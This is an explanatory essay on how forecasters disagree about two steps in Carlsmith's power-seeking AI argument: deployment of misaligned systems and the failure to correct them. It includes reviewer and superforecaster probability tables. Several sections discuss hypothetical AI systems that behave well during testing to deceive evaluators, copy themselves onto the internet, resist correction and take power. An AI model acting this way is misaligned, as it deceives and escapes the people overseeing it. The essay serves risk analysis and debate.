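# How far forecasters disagree on whether misaligned AI would be deployed and not stopped

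## The two steps and the questions that measure them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or otherwise do lasting damage to humanity's long-term prospects. Much of the concern is about misaligned systems. An AI system behaves in a misaligned way when it does something its designers did not intend because of a problem with its objectives. If the system can plan, and more power would help it reach those objectives, it may try to gain or keep power over people. This is usually called misaligned power-seeking.

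There are no past cases from which to calculate how often this would end in catastrophe, so people who want a number tend to split the scenario into steps, give each a probability and multiply. Some steps are about technology, such as whether anyone can build these systems and how hard it is to give them the right objectives. Two are about what people do: whether they deploy dangerous systems despite warning signs, and whether they then fail to stop them.

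Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out one such chain of steps. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, then invited outside reviewers to give their own probabilities for the steps. Superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate forecasts on short-term questions, later gave theirs too. What these probabilities mean depends a good deal on the exact wording of the steps.

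### Six premises and one product

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans to achieve its objectives. That model is good enough to represent what the system would gain from more power over people and its surroundings. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans ahead but doesn't meet the last condition because its model covers only the board.

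The chain has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. Each probability after the first is conditional, meaning the probability that a premise is true if all the earlier ones are.

| Premise | In plain words | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
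| 3. Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. High-Impact Failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
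| 6. Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fourth premise is the deployment step and the fifth is the non-correction step. The 65% on the deployment step assumes that the first three premises are true. On the same figures, the overall chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 is about 14%, which is the product of the probabilities of the first four premises.

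The total comes to about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit all six premises, such as power-seeking by systems too limited to count as APS. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, and he repeated that figure when he announced a shorter version of the report in 2023. He did not give new figures for the premises in the 2022 note, so the 65% and 40% for the two human steps are still those of 2021.

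Those two steps strongly affect the total. With his other four numbers unchanged, setting both human steps to 90% raises the total to about 16%, and setting both to 10% lowers it to about 0.2%. Two people who agree completely about the technology could therefore give totals that differ by a factor of about eighty.

### Why anyone would deploy a misaligned system

Carlsmith defines deployment as the point where a system leaves development and testing and gains influence on the real world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. He treats this as a single moment for simplicity, but grants that it is often gradual in practice. If a system gains such influence by breaking out of its test environment, he calls that unintentional deployment, which he does not consider the main risk.

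He starts from a presumption against the premise. A technology that is hard to make safe won't necessarily cause a string of accidents, because people may not use it. A company whose cleaning robots kept killing cats would have trouble selling them. Developers also face lawsuits and regulation, and the people in charge don't want to be harmed themselves. So the systems to worry about are the useful ones that behave well in every test but would seek power later, under conditions the tests did not cover.

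The decision to deploy then depends on what the decision-makers believe about the system, and on what they stand to gain or lose if it is aligned and if it is not. Their beliefs can be wrong because they tested too little, or because the world changes after release and the system faces situations nobody anticipated. The system may also deceive them. A system with long-term objectives can do more to advance those objectives once it is deployed, so it has an incentive to behave well during testing. If it understands what the testers are looking for, good test results are weaker evidence about its objectives.

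Accurate beliefs may not be enough either. A misaligned system could still earn a great deal of money, or help with a pandemic or a war, before it caused any trouble, and its owners might expect to contain the trouble when it came. Much of the potential harm would also fall on other people. Carlsmith points out that a single deployment may add only a little risk, so that the choice looks reasonable to whoever makes it, while the risks add up across many deployments. As an illustration, a hundred deployments that each carried an independent 1% risk would together carry a 63% risk of at least one failure. (The risks would probably not be independent in practice, since developers might share methods that either work or do not, and that would change the figure.)

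Competition makes this worse. A developer that takes time over safety can lose its lead to one that does not, and the prospect of losing it can push a cautious developer to take more risk. The danger also grows with the number of developers, because more will be able to build APS systems once a few can, and it takes only some of them to be overconfident or reckless. Carlsmith does not regard any of this as inevitable. Many industries have fierce competition and first-mover advantages without a collapse in safety, because liability and regulation keep safety standards up. He calls it an empirical question whether AI will follow that pattern.

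He shows his own intuition most clearly in a thought experiment. Scientists breed chimpanzees far cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or win elections for anyone who gets their rewards right, but they do not care about people and would take power if that got them more food. He thinks everyone would find it harder and harder to leave them in the laboratory, and that anyone who did would lose to rivals who let them out. The example makes the temptation vivid but gives no evidence about how strong the restraints would be.

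Carlsmith gives three reasons for the 35% chance that the deployment step does not happen. First, he expects a good number of warning shots beforehand, meaning misaligned power-seeking in systems still weak enough to be corrected, so the premise requires that people have not responded to them adequately. Second, the misaligned systems might have short time horizons or limited abilities, which would cap the damage. Third, failures on the scale of trillions of dollars are very large mistakes, which companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid. He weighs these reasons against the number of actors, their uneven sense of responsibility, and his pessimism about international coordination, for which he cites climate change.

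The first and third of these reasons are about how people behave, and the second is about the AI. Someone could therefore agree with his 65% while being much more pessimistic or optimistic about people's behavior.

### What it takes to stop a system already in use

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice a system seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. This can be trivial, as when a laboratory sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, as when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

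He does not assume that AI systems would succeed in disempowering humanity. They would need things like computing power, money, control of factories or weapons, and human helpers, and people would be guarding all of these with AI tools of their own. Being better than humans at some tasks would still leave AI systems far from all-powerful. The premise also doesn't require a single dominant system, since many competing systems could leave humans just as powerless.

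Carlsmith thinks many people are too optimistic about warning shots, for several quite different reasons. They hope that if progress is gradual, weak systems will misbehave first, everyone will see it, and developers will fix the problem or hold back.

Developers can notice a problem without solving it, and some fixes only hide it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid the lies they can detect. Warning shots may also become rarer as systems become more capable, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts at power would fail. This would look like success from the outside, even if nobody had made the systems safer. Finally, even if everyone knew that the existing methods were inadequate, some developers would go ahead because they judged the risk lower or were willing to take more of it. He can imagine systems staying in use even though every reasonably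 cautious actor in the world knows they are dangerous.

A more hopeful possibility is a corrective feedback loop, in which a serious incident leads companies to recall products, legislators to pass laws and governments to sign agreements, changing the conditions under which the next system is deployed. A frightening enough incident might even lead to a worldwide ban that had seemed out of the question. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and mentions technologies that humanity has limited in the past. But correction takes time, and there is little of it if AI capabilities grow very fast, for instance because AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Correction also requires a way to make systems safe that doesn't burden developers too much, since otherwise careful developers fall behind careless ones. And it requires failures that people can see, but a misaligned system might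 behave well for years after its release and seek power only when its odds of success had improved.

He arrives at 40% from all of this, and his explanation is short. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he estimates, following two economists, that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. Damage on that scale is far short of the complete disempowerment of humanity and need not lead to it. But a world that has already let things go this far is in serious trouble, and although he thinks it might still bring the problem under control, he is far from certain that it would. He doesn't use a model or a count of cases to get from these considerations to 40% rather than 20% or 70%.

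### Where the answer to a warning goes

One might expect the chain to include the question that most people would want answered first: if a system gave a clear warning, how likely is it that somebody would deploy it anyway? None of the six premises isolates that probability. The deployment step combines cases in which a warning came and people ignored it with cases in which no warning came at all. Write W for a clear warning and D for the deployment step. Then

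P(D) = P(W) × P(D given W) + P(no W) × P(D given no W).

A 65% estimate for P(D) is consistent with different responses to a clear warning. If a warning is 80% likely, and the step would come true 90% of the time without one, then people go ahead to disaster after a warning about 59% of the time. If a warning is only 50% likely, and the step would come true 95% of the time without one, the figure is 35%. These inputs are invented, but both sets are reasonable. The damage threshold makes P(D) an even less clear measure of how people respond to warnings. If people recklessly deployed a system after a loud warning and it did $300 billion of damage before they shut it down, the premise would still be false because the damage was below the threshold.

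Willingness to deploy also affects the third premise, which comes before the deployment step. That premise compares safe systems with unsafe ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy", and a system's attractiveness depends partly on how cautious its buyers are. When Carlsmith explains his 40% for this premise, he includes regulation, liability and fear of a backlash among the things that would make a doubtful system less attractive. Someone optimistic about human caution can therefore give the third premise a lower probability. The next question assumes that the premise is true, so the same person may give the deployment step a fairly high probability.

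How people respond to warnings likewise affects both the fourth premise and the fifth. Suppose two forecasters are sure, given the first three premises, that the world will get one serious scare from misaligned AI. Both think there is an 80% chance that people will respond well enough to prevent disempowerment, and that nothing else can prevent it. The first expects the scare to cause $200 billion in damage. A good response would then keep the damage under a trillion dollars, so this forecaster answers 20% for the deployment step and 100% for the non-correction step. The second expects the scare to cause $2 trillion in damage, and so answers 100% and 20%. Their answers to each question are far apart, although they disagree only about how much damage the scare would cause.

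Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps removes this problem, since both forecasters get 20%. Carlsmith's figures give 26%. The product is a better basis for comparing people than either step alone, though it still leaves out any optimism already reflected in their estimates for the third premise.

### How firmly to hold the numbers

Carlsmith warns about this himself. He does not think the premises are precise enough for the kind of forecasting a prediction market requires, and he wants readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Two people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. A single person can at least stick to one interpretation throughout, and Carlsmith considers the overall probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 less ambiguous than the premises behind it. Open Philanthropy gave the reviewers similar guidance in *Alignment report reviewer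 questions*, the form that went with the report. It described some of the claims as "imprecisely operationalized" and wanted only a loose sense of where each reviewer stood.

His central estimate of the total was also unstable, moving between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. The total reached about 40% when he used high-end values for every premise. He noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already worried about it, which could have raised his estimate. He also mentioned that the multiple-stage fallacy could have lowered it. This is the alleged error of reaching too low a total by multiplying many step probabilities without properly conditioning them on one another.

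As a partial check, he wrote a version with three premises instead of six. It merges deployment, non-correction and catastrophe into one step, to which he gives 20%. In the longer version, his probabilities for those three steps multiply to about 25%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the short version does not assume strong incentives to build APS systems. Still, a five-point gap between one careful person's answers suggests that small differences between people deserve little attention.

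A few standard measures describe how much forecasters disagree. Suppose eight people answer a question with 1%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 50% and 95%. The median is the middle of the ordered list, here 25%, halfway between 20% and 30%. If the last person changed 95% to 60%, the median would still be 25%. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers, here from 10% to 50%. It shows how far apart the answers are once the extremes at both ends are left out.

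Percentage points are a poor measure of disagreement near 0% or 100%. Answers of 0.1% and 1% are less than one point apart, but the second treats the event as ten times as likely. Odds reflect such differences better. They are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 50% is odds of 1 and 10% is odds of one ninth. Going from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten, as does going from 99% to 99.9%. Going from 50% to 51% barely changes them.

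Medians can also mislead when questions form a chain, because multiplying a group's median answers to the separate steps can give a probability that nobody in the group holds. For example, the forecasters with the $200 billion scare and the $2 trillion scare each put the probability of both steps happening at 20%. Their median is 60% on the deployment step and 60% on the non-correction step, which multiply to 36%.

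## Twelve invited reviewers of the Carlsmith report

Open Philanthropy sent Carlsmith's April 2021 draft to a range of outsiders and asked for their probabilities and objections. Carlsmith (2021) collected the answers in a December 2021 post, *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He added Eli Lifland's review in 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in 2023, bringing the number of public reviews to twelve. An academic economist also wrote a review but did not want it made public.

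In the discussion below the post, Carlsmith explained that Open Philanthropy approached some of the twelve reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report, in one direction or the other, and wanted the best objections. It chose others as thoughtful people with different backgrounds, and a few came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. When a reader remarked on the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers, Carlsmith replied that he would like more reviews from them, but that their reactions had not been the priority. The twelve are therefore not a sample of any wider population. Because they were chosen partly for their disagreements, their estimates will be widely spread, so their reasons are more informative here than the range.

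Four of the reviewers are philosophers: Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long known for pessimism about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Neel Nanda also wrote reviews. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team (Anonymous 1) and an academic computer scientist (Anonymous 2).

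The Open Philanthropy form suggested using bets to understand rough subjective probabilities. For example, someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather bet $10,000 on one face of a ten-sided die than on the event. The form put the question about the deployment step after the summary of Carlsmith's chapter on correction rather than after the one on deployment, so reviewers had just read about early warnings and feedback loops when they reached it. That may have led some of them to count successful correction as a reason for a low answer.

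The reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's own figures. Four of them gave the same 80% as he did for the second premise, on incentives. Fewer matched him on the two human steps, where only Aschenbrenner gave Carlsmith's 65% and nobody gave his 40%.

### The numbers

| Reviewer | Deployment step | Non-correction step | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |
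| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 80% | far below 1% | below 1% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |

Soares worked mainly with the report's three-premise version and gave its merged last step 95%. The separate figures in the table come from *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), where he estimated all six premises "off the cuff", rounding to the nearest five points. He suspected that his probabilities for the later premises would rise if he thought about them longer.

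Anonymous 2 gave bounds instead of figures. This reviewer put the chance that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe at far below 0.1%, and Carlsmith noted that they may have misread that premise, which was the last one. That is some reason to be wary of their answer on the premise just before it.

Without Soares, the median is 65% for the deployment step and 50% for the non-correction step. Anonymous 2's bounds don't affect these medians, since any figure above 80% or below 1% would leave them unchanged. Including Soares's off-the-cuff figures raises the medians to 72.5% and 57%. Multiplying each reviewer's two probabilities gives a median product of 20% without Soares and 30% with him. Multiplying the two medians without him would instead give 32.5%, well above the 20% median product.

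The middle half of the eleven answers runs from 40% to 90% on deployment and from 20% to 80% on non-correction. The highest odds on deployment are about 170 times the lowest. On non-correction, the factor is about 3,800 if Thorstad's 0.5% is the lowest answer, and more if Anonymous 2 meant something lower. Without those two reviewers, the non-correction answers run from 20% to 95%, and the factor falls to 76.

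Nine reviewers gave usable figures for all of the first five premises, none below 1%. They disagree about as much over the two human steps as over the first three premises, which concern the technology. Multiplied together, their probabilities for the first three premises range from 2.4% to 52%, and those for the two human steps range from 9% to 86%. The highest odds are about 44 times the lowest for the first three premises and about 60 times the lowest for the human steps.

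Wallace and Anonymous 1 both put the overall risk at about 2%, but they disagree widely about the human steps. Wallace gives a 2.4% chance that the first three premises are all true and, if they are, a 71% chance that things go badly through both human steps. Anonymous 1's figures are 36% and 9%, which make dangerous systems much more likely but reflect much more confidence that people will deal with them. Wallace's recorded objections are all about the AI. He expects APS systems to take longer to arrive, and he suspects that learning to build them at all will go together with learning how their goals work.

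### Aschenbrenner's case for correction

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 65% for the deployment step with little comment. He found damage on the scale of climate change quite plausible, since a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of damage without powerful AI. He halved the non-correction step to 20% and spent most of his review explaining why.

He regards human society as a collection of "depraved agents" that keep one another in check by competing. He describes China as a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, which other countries contain. He describes Amazon as a powerful company whose goals differ from society's, but which society more or less directs towards useful ends. He expected the same to happen with misaligned AI, because the first APS systems would appear in a world already full of capable AI, including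 specialised systems for cyber defence, and people could use one system to fight another.

Carlsmith replied that competition among powerful agents does not protect everyone. No single human has taken over the world, and people constantly hold one another in check, but chimpanzees are still powerless. He imagined a world of many APS systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website and able to restrain the others, in which no human institution can compete with any of them. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if humans themselves stay competitive. China and Amazon are weak evidence on that point because both are made up of people and rely on them to do their work.

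Carlsmith saw two ways humans could keep up. They might build aligned APS systems as capable as the misaligned ones, which would be excellent, but the third premise assumes that this is hard. Or they might rely on other advantages, such as simpler AI tools, good cybersecurity, control of computing hardware and existing armies. He thought this would be a temporary fix at best if the frontier systems kept improving, and he guessed that he and Aschenbrenner disagreed mainly about its value. To set AI systems to fight one another, the people in charge would also need enough control over a misaligned system to make it fight as they wished, which is much of what they had failed to achieve. They would also be tempted to give it more resources so that it won.

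Aschenbrenner's most concrete argument was about computing hardware. He thought a system trying to take over the world would need a large share of the world's computing power, which depends on physical chips and data centres. The US Navy could stop shipments, and missiles could destroy the buildings. Carlsmith answered that training takes far more computing power than running the finished system, so a system that already exists might be dangerous with a small share. It could then buy more, hack into it, or persuade people to provide it. The people able to order a strike might not be sure enough of the danger, or might consider the political or military consequences too serious. These are sensible reasons for doubt, but they don't show how often a government would hesitate, and neither man offered a probability for it.

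Aschenbrenner said his argument would fail if AI systems behaved well for ten years while every country handed over its institutions and armed forces to them, and then turned on everyone at once. He found this implausible because many different systems, including American and Chinese military systems built to defend against each other, would have to fail in the same way and hide it from the beginning. Carlsmith thought the failures could easily be correlated without any plot, because if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

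Carlsmith also expected misaligned systems to take power more often than they were given it. For example, a system might copy itself onto the internet and quietly start making money. Aschenbrenner seemed to him to assume that people would correct anything short of a takeover, but Carlsmith thought such a system might become one more of the many problems the world lives with. In a slow transition, though, he would expect humans and moderately powerful AI systems to trade and bargain in complicated ways, instead of a single AI bloc forming, and he found some comfort in that.

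Aschenbrenner thought that society is far too cautious about new technology, and his best evidence was how governments acted during the Covid pandemic. Regulators shut down the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a new variant was spreading. No country ran human challenge trials in 2020, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, although he thought a country that did so could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more and gained a huge competitive advantage. Carlsmith accepted that this kind of caution would help, but noted that gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, seems to be a case of too little caution.

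The vaccine cases are about whether officials let people use a product, even under competitive pressure, so they bear on deployment at least as much as on correction. Aschenbrenner used them to support his low figure for the non-correction step and did not change the 65%.

His 20% isn't quite an answer to the question either. He wrote that he was mostly counting catastrophic disempowerment. If AI takes over, he expects it to be only subtly misaligned, because people would fight hard against anything worse. His example is an AI that maximises economic output and neglects opera. If he had counted these milder takeovers, his figure for non-correction would have been higher, and he said that his 50% for the final premise would have been lower. Carlsmith disagreed about how people would react as well as about the outcome. He thought that in most worlds where humanity loses power, people would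 badly want to stop it but be unable to.

### The same optimism in two places

Anonymous 1 also trusts people to react, but gave almost the opposite numbers, 10% and then 90%. According to Carlsmith's summary, this reviewer expects warning shots and feedback loops to prevent high-impact failures.

If the first three premises are true, Aschenbrenner's figures imply a 65% chance that misaligned AI causes more than a trillion dollars of damage. That is made up of a 52% chance that people regain control and a 13% chance that they lose it for good. Anonymous 1's figures imply a 10% chance of that much damage, made up of a 1% chance that people regain control and a 9% chance that they lose it for good.

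In odds, the two reviewers' answers differ by a factor of 17 on the deployment step and 36 on the non-correction step, but their products differ by a factor of only 1.5. Aschenbrenner expects most successful correction to come after damage passes a trillion dollars, while Anonymous 1 expects it to come before. Anonymous 1 could give 90% on the non-correction step without having a low opinion of human institutions. If warnings normally work, they have already failed in a world where damage has passed that mark, so there is less reason to expect a recovery.

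Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 still disagree about how likely a trillion-dollar disaster is in these worlds. Aschenbrenner expects one to be more likely than not, while Anonymous 1 expects people to avoid one nine times out of ten. The difference matters to anyone who cares about disasters short of human disempowerment.

Garfinkel gave 50% and 30% on the Open Philanthropy form, but said that he found the two steps hard to judge separately. He didn't know what to picture as a trillion dollars of damage. It might be a financial crash, a pandemic from a laboratory leak, a bad economic policy or the collapse of a very valuable company, and some of these would be much more alarming than others as a sign of where things were heading. He would rather have skipped the deployment step and estimated the chance of permanent disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous, and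 added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without causing any damage, for instance by running a thriving economy of their own.

Garfinkel also wanted to know what losing control would look like, because the chance of correction depends on it. People might lose a little influence to machines each year, or they might lose control in a single disaster. Carlsmith was more optimistic about the gradual version, where people could notice the problem and coordinate. He gave most weight to a group of systems gaining a decisive advantage, and to a short period, perhaps under five years, in which misaligned systems around the world gained power for many separate reasons. A reviewer who had the gradual version in mind could reasonably give a lower probability than Carlsmith without being more optimistic about people.

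The twelve reviewers' answers give no support to the idea that their disagreement would mostly vanish if everyone used the same dividing line between the steps. If the dividing line were the main cause, reviewers with high answers on deployment would tend to have low answers on non-correction. Instead, the rank correlation between the two answers is about 0.3 without Soares and about 0.4 with Soares included, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. This is weak evidence because there are so few reviewers. The products still range from below 1% to 90%.

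### Warnings that never come, or change nothing

Soares and Kokotajlo have the two highest products in the table, and both put the non-correction step at 95%. Soares expects the people in charge to behave badly even when the danger is visible. In one scenario he sketched, a system draws up plans to kill everyone, and its developers retrain it until the plans stop appearing, despite warnings that this will only hide the behaviour. In another, a team releases a system it knows to be unsafe because a government already has a copy and is using it more recklessly. He argued that an AI wouldn't need to look very good to get deployed, because the relevant people would feel cornered and be under strong pressure to persuade themselves that all was well.

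Carlsmith found the second sketch easy to imagine but doubted the first, at least in so blatant a form. He expected a much bigger reaction than a round of retraining if the head of a leading AI company saw a system planning, step by step, to kill all humans. He pointed out that incompetence can also help, as when people are suspicious of a strange technology or overreact to a small accident.

Soares made two separate arguments about what happens after deployment. The first is that warning shots that do a trillion dollars of damage will be rare. He thinks the effects of a system's thinking grow abruptly as the thinking improves, so AI could go quickly from too weak to do that much damage to strong enough to kill everyone.

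That argument alone could justify a very high answer on the non-correction step. Suppose that only one in twenty systems that do a trillion dollars of damage is too weak to go on and disempower humanity. Even if people responded perfectly to that one, the step would still be 95% likely. An answer like Soares's can therefore come from a belief about how AI improves, without any particular view about how well people would respond. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been considering revising his own figure for this step, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed.

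Soares's second argument is that people would not act on a warning. He called the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics and predicted that the world would not even stop gain-of-function research, even though he thought it had dubious benefits, huge risks and only a handful of academic supporters. AI, he argued, would have enormous business interests behind it and visible economic benefits. He expected people to explain away a failure by saying that the system erred because it was too stupid.

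Carlsmith found the gain-of-function example "fairly compelling", but thought Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were also instructive, since those much smaller disasters had changed how societies treated nuclear power. He then described a more extreme case in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and releases a biological weapon that kills 50 million people, and the world regains control only by turning off the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He could readily imagine research bans after that, and countries threatening to bomb one another's data centres. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough to change how people thought about AI, but he didn't expect it to happen, because a system that could do so much could probably complete its takeover.

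This narrows their disagreement. Both think a horrifying enough failure might prompt the world to act, but they disagree about whether the world could survive such a failure. They also disagree about smaller warnings, and real cases support each view.

Soares and Aschenbrenner draw opposite conclusions from the pandemic, though neither derives a numerical estimate from it. Aschenbrenner sees governments that were too cautious to approve vaccines quickly, while Soares sees a world that suffered a catastrophe and would not prepare for the next one. Both descriptions could be true, since blocking a new product is a different task from organising expensive preparations against a future danger. Which is the better guide depends on whether people would need official permission to use dangerous AI.

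Kokotajlo's reasons are close to those of Soares. According to Carlsmith's summary, he thinks much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots. He sees many ways not to get suitable ones, and expects civilisation's response to be inadequate. Once high-impact failures occur, he considers disempowerment very likely. His six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he put the total at 65%, partly because he worries about the multiple-stage fallacy. Even if both human steps were certain, the total would stay below 65%, because his figures for the first three premises multiply to only 52%.

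### How many developers, and how rational

Lifland, who gave 90% and 80%, thought the report's breakdown of the risk led people to underestimate how many developers there would be, because it prompted them to ask whether a particular system would disempower humanity. He preferred to ask what situation would make the world safe, much as a board-game player considers which positions are likely to win. He thought safety would require the world to reach and stay in a state where no one deploys an AI system that disempowers humanity.

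This makes correction look harder, because a single success is not enough. If the world had a 5% chance each year of failing to contain some new misaligned system, and the years were independent, the chance of at least one failure in twenty years would be 64%. The 5% is invented, and the real risk might fall as people learned from experience. But someone who pictures correction as shutting down one system could easily give a more hopeful estimate than someone who pictures keeping every later developer in check. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a safe state was important and that the report could have stressed it more. But he thought that asking about good futures in general would bring in too much else, including the misuse of aligned AI and risks unrelated to AI.

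Anonymous 1 disagrees with Lifland on this point. This reviewer called Carlsmith's comparison with climate change misleading, because many more actors can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems. If only a few organisations can build them, regulators have fewer developers to monitor and a reckless newcomer is less likely. The number of capable developers is also easier to find evidence about than the general competence of civilisation, because people can count them, or at least estimate their number from the cost of training and the spread of know-how.

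Nanda thought that Carlsmith, in discussing the decision to deploy, relied too much on rational agents weighing pros and cons and said too little about biases. The difference matters because better safety tests or heavier legal liability would change the choice of a developer who calculates well, but might do much less to change the mind of one who has already decided that the system is fine. Nanda also wanted Carlsmith to treat warning shots as a separate variable. His 63% for deployment is almost the same as Carlsmith's estimate, and his 64% for non-correction is well above Carlsmith's, but without that variable the estimates don't show how likely he thinks people are to heed a clear warning.

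Levinstein, at 80% and 50%, wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems and to advantages humans might have other than intelligence. He also raised the possibility that people would give AI systems power voluntarily, which is hard to fit into a question about whether people manage to stop something. Garfinkel had a similar worry about the world Robin Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, where software copies of human brains dominate the economy. Carlsmith granted that it would be an edge case for his definition if such beings took over through trade that everyone consented to, but most people would not have wanted the result on reflection. Two reviewers could therefore predict the same future and give different answers.

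Tarsney was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding high-impact failures and gave that step 40%. His 50% for non-correction is slightly above Carlsmith's figure. He thought it plausible that, in worlds where AI systems disempowered humanity, humans ought to have given them power but hadn't. He therefore gave 80% to the final premise, which concerns how bad the outcome would be. This view has no obvious bearing on whether people could prevent that outcome.

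### Two answers below one percent

Thorstad's 0.5% means that humanity would avoid permanent disempowerment 199 times out of 200 if misaligned AI had done more than a trillion dollars of damage. The odds implied by the next lowest exact answer, Aschenbrenner's 20%, are about fifty times as high. According to Carlsmith's summary, Thorstad was sceptical of permanent disempowerment and wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different objectives would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any objective.

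Thorstad has since developed the second complaint in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), where he argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity rests on a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough. If he is right, misaligned power-seeking is less likely to arise, which fits the 0.1% he gave for the third premise. The argument does much less to support his 0.5% for the non-correction step, because that question assumes that deployed systems are already seeking power and doing enormous damage. For that figure he needs a separate reason to think that people would recover, or that no loss of power would be permanent.

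The third premise also lowers his total of 0.00002% more. Replacing his 0.1% for that premise with Carlsmith's 40% would multiply the total by 400, while replacing his 0.5% with Carlsmith's 40% would multiply it by 80 and still leave it below 0.002%.

Anonymous 2 suggested that warning shots and corrective feedback might come from people misusing AI, before any misaligned system caused serious trouble. A society that had already dealt with AI-assisted crime or attacks might have laws and defences ready when a system began to seek power for itself. This is plausible, and it avoids Soares's objection that misaligned systems may be too weak to cause alarm until they are too strong to stop. But defences against criminals would help only to the extent that a misaligned system used similar methods. It is also hard to see how this mechanism could push the non-correction step far below 1%, since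 the same reviewer gave more than 80% to the deployment step. Those answers imply that what society learned from misuse would usually not prevent a trillion dollars of damage, but would almost always prevent anything worse.

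## Twenty-one superforecasters who answered the same questions

In September 2022 Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, collected probabilities from 21 of them for Carlsmith's six premises. They are a useful second panel because superforecasters qualify by being accurate on other questions, regardless of their views on AI, whereas Open Philanthropy picked some of the invited reviewers because it expected them to disagree with Carlsmith. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed, with a contract worth $231,000. The contract also covered forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely it was to cause human extinction or permanently limit humanity's potential.

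The superforecasters filled in almost the same survey as the invited reviewers. The updated version of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* mentions one addition, a question about the multiple-stage fallacy. Ten of the 21 superforecasters described themselves as AI experts. They first worked alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another's views as a team, and twelve more superforecasters joined them. Everyone could update their answers one last time in May 2023.

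### The answers they gave alone

The table lists the first-round answers, ordered by the product of the two human steps. The last two columns show the product of each forecaster's six answers and the total that forecaster stated.

| Forecaster | Deployment step | Non-correction step | Product of the two | All six multiplied | Stated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI expert 3 | 30% | 70% | 21% | 7.8% | 7.7% |
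| Non-expert 6 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 16% | 12% |
| Non-expert 4 | 60% | 30% | 18% | 0.38% | 0.4% |
| Non-expert 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 2 | 25% | 40% | 10% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| AI expert 5 | 80% | 12% | 9.6% | 0.16% | 0.2% |
| Non-expert 7 | 35% | 20% | 7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AI expert 7 | 20% | 33% | 6.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| AI expert 9 | 40% | 15% | 6% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 11 | 50% | 10% | 5% | 0.29% | 0.3% |
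| Non-expert 5 | 40% | 4% | 1.6% | 0.23% | 0.2% |
| AI expert 6 | 2% | 50% | 1% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Non-expert 3 | 60% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.01% | less than 1% |
| AI expert 4 | 7% | 5% | 0.35% | 0.007% | 5% |
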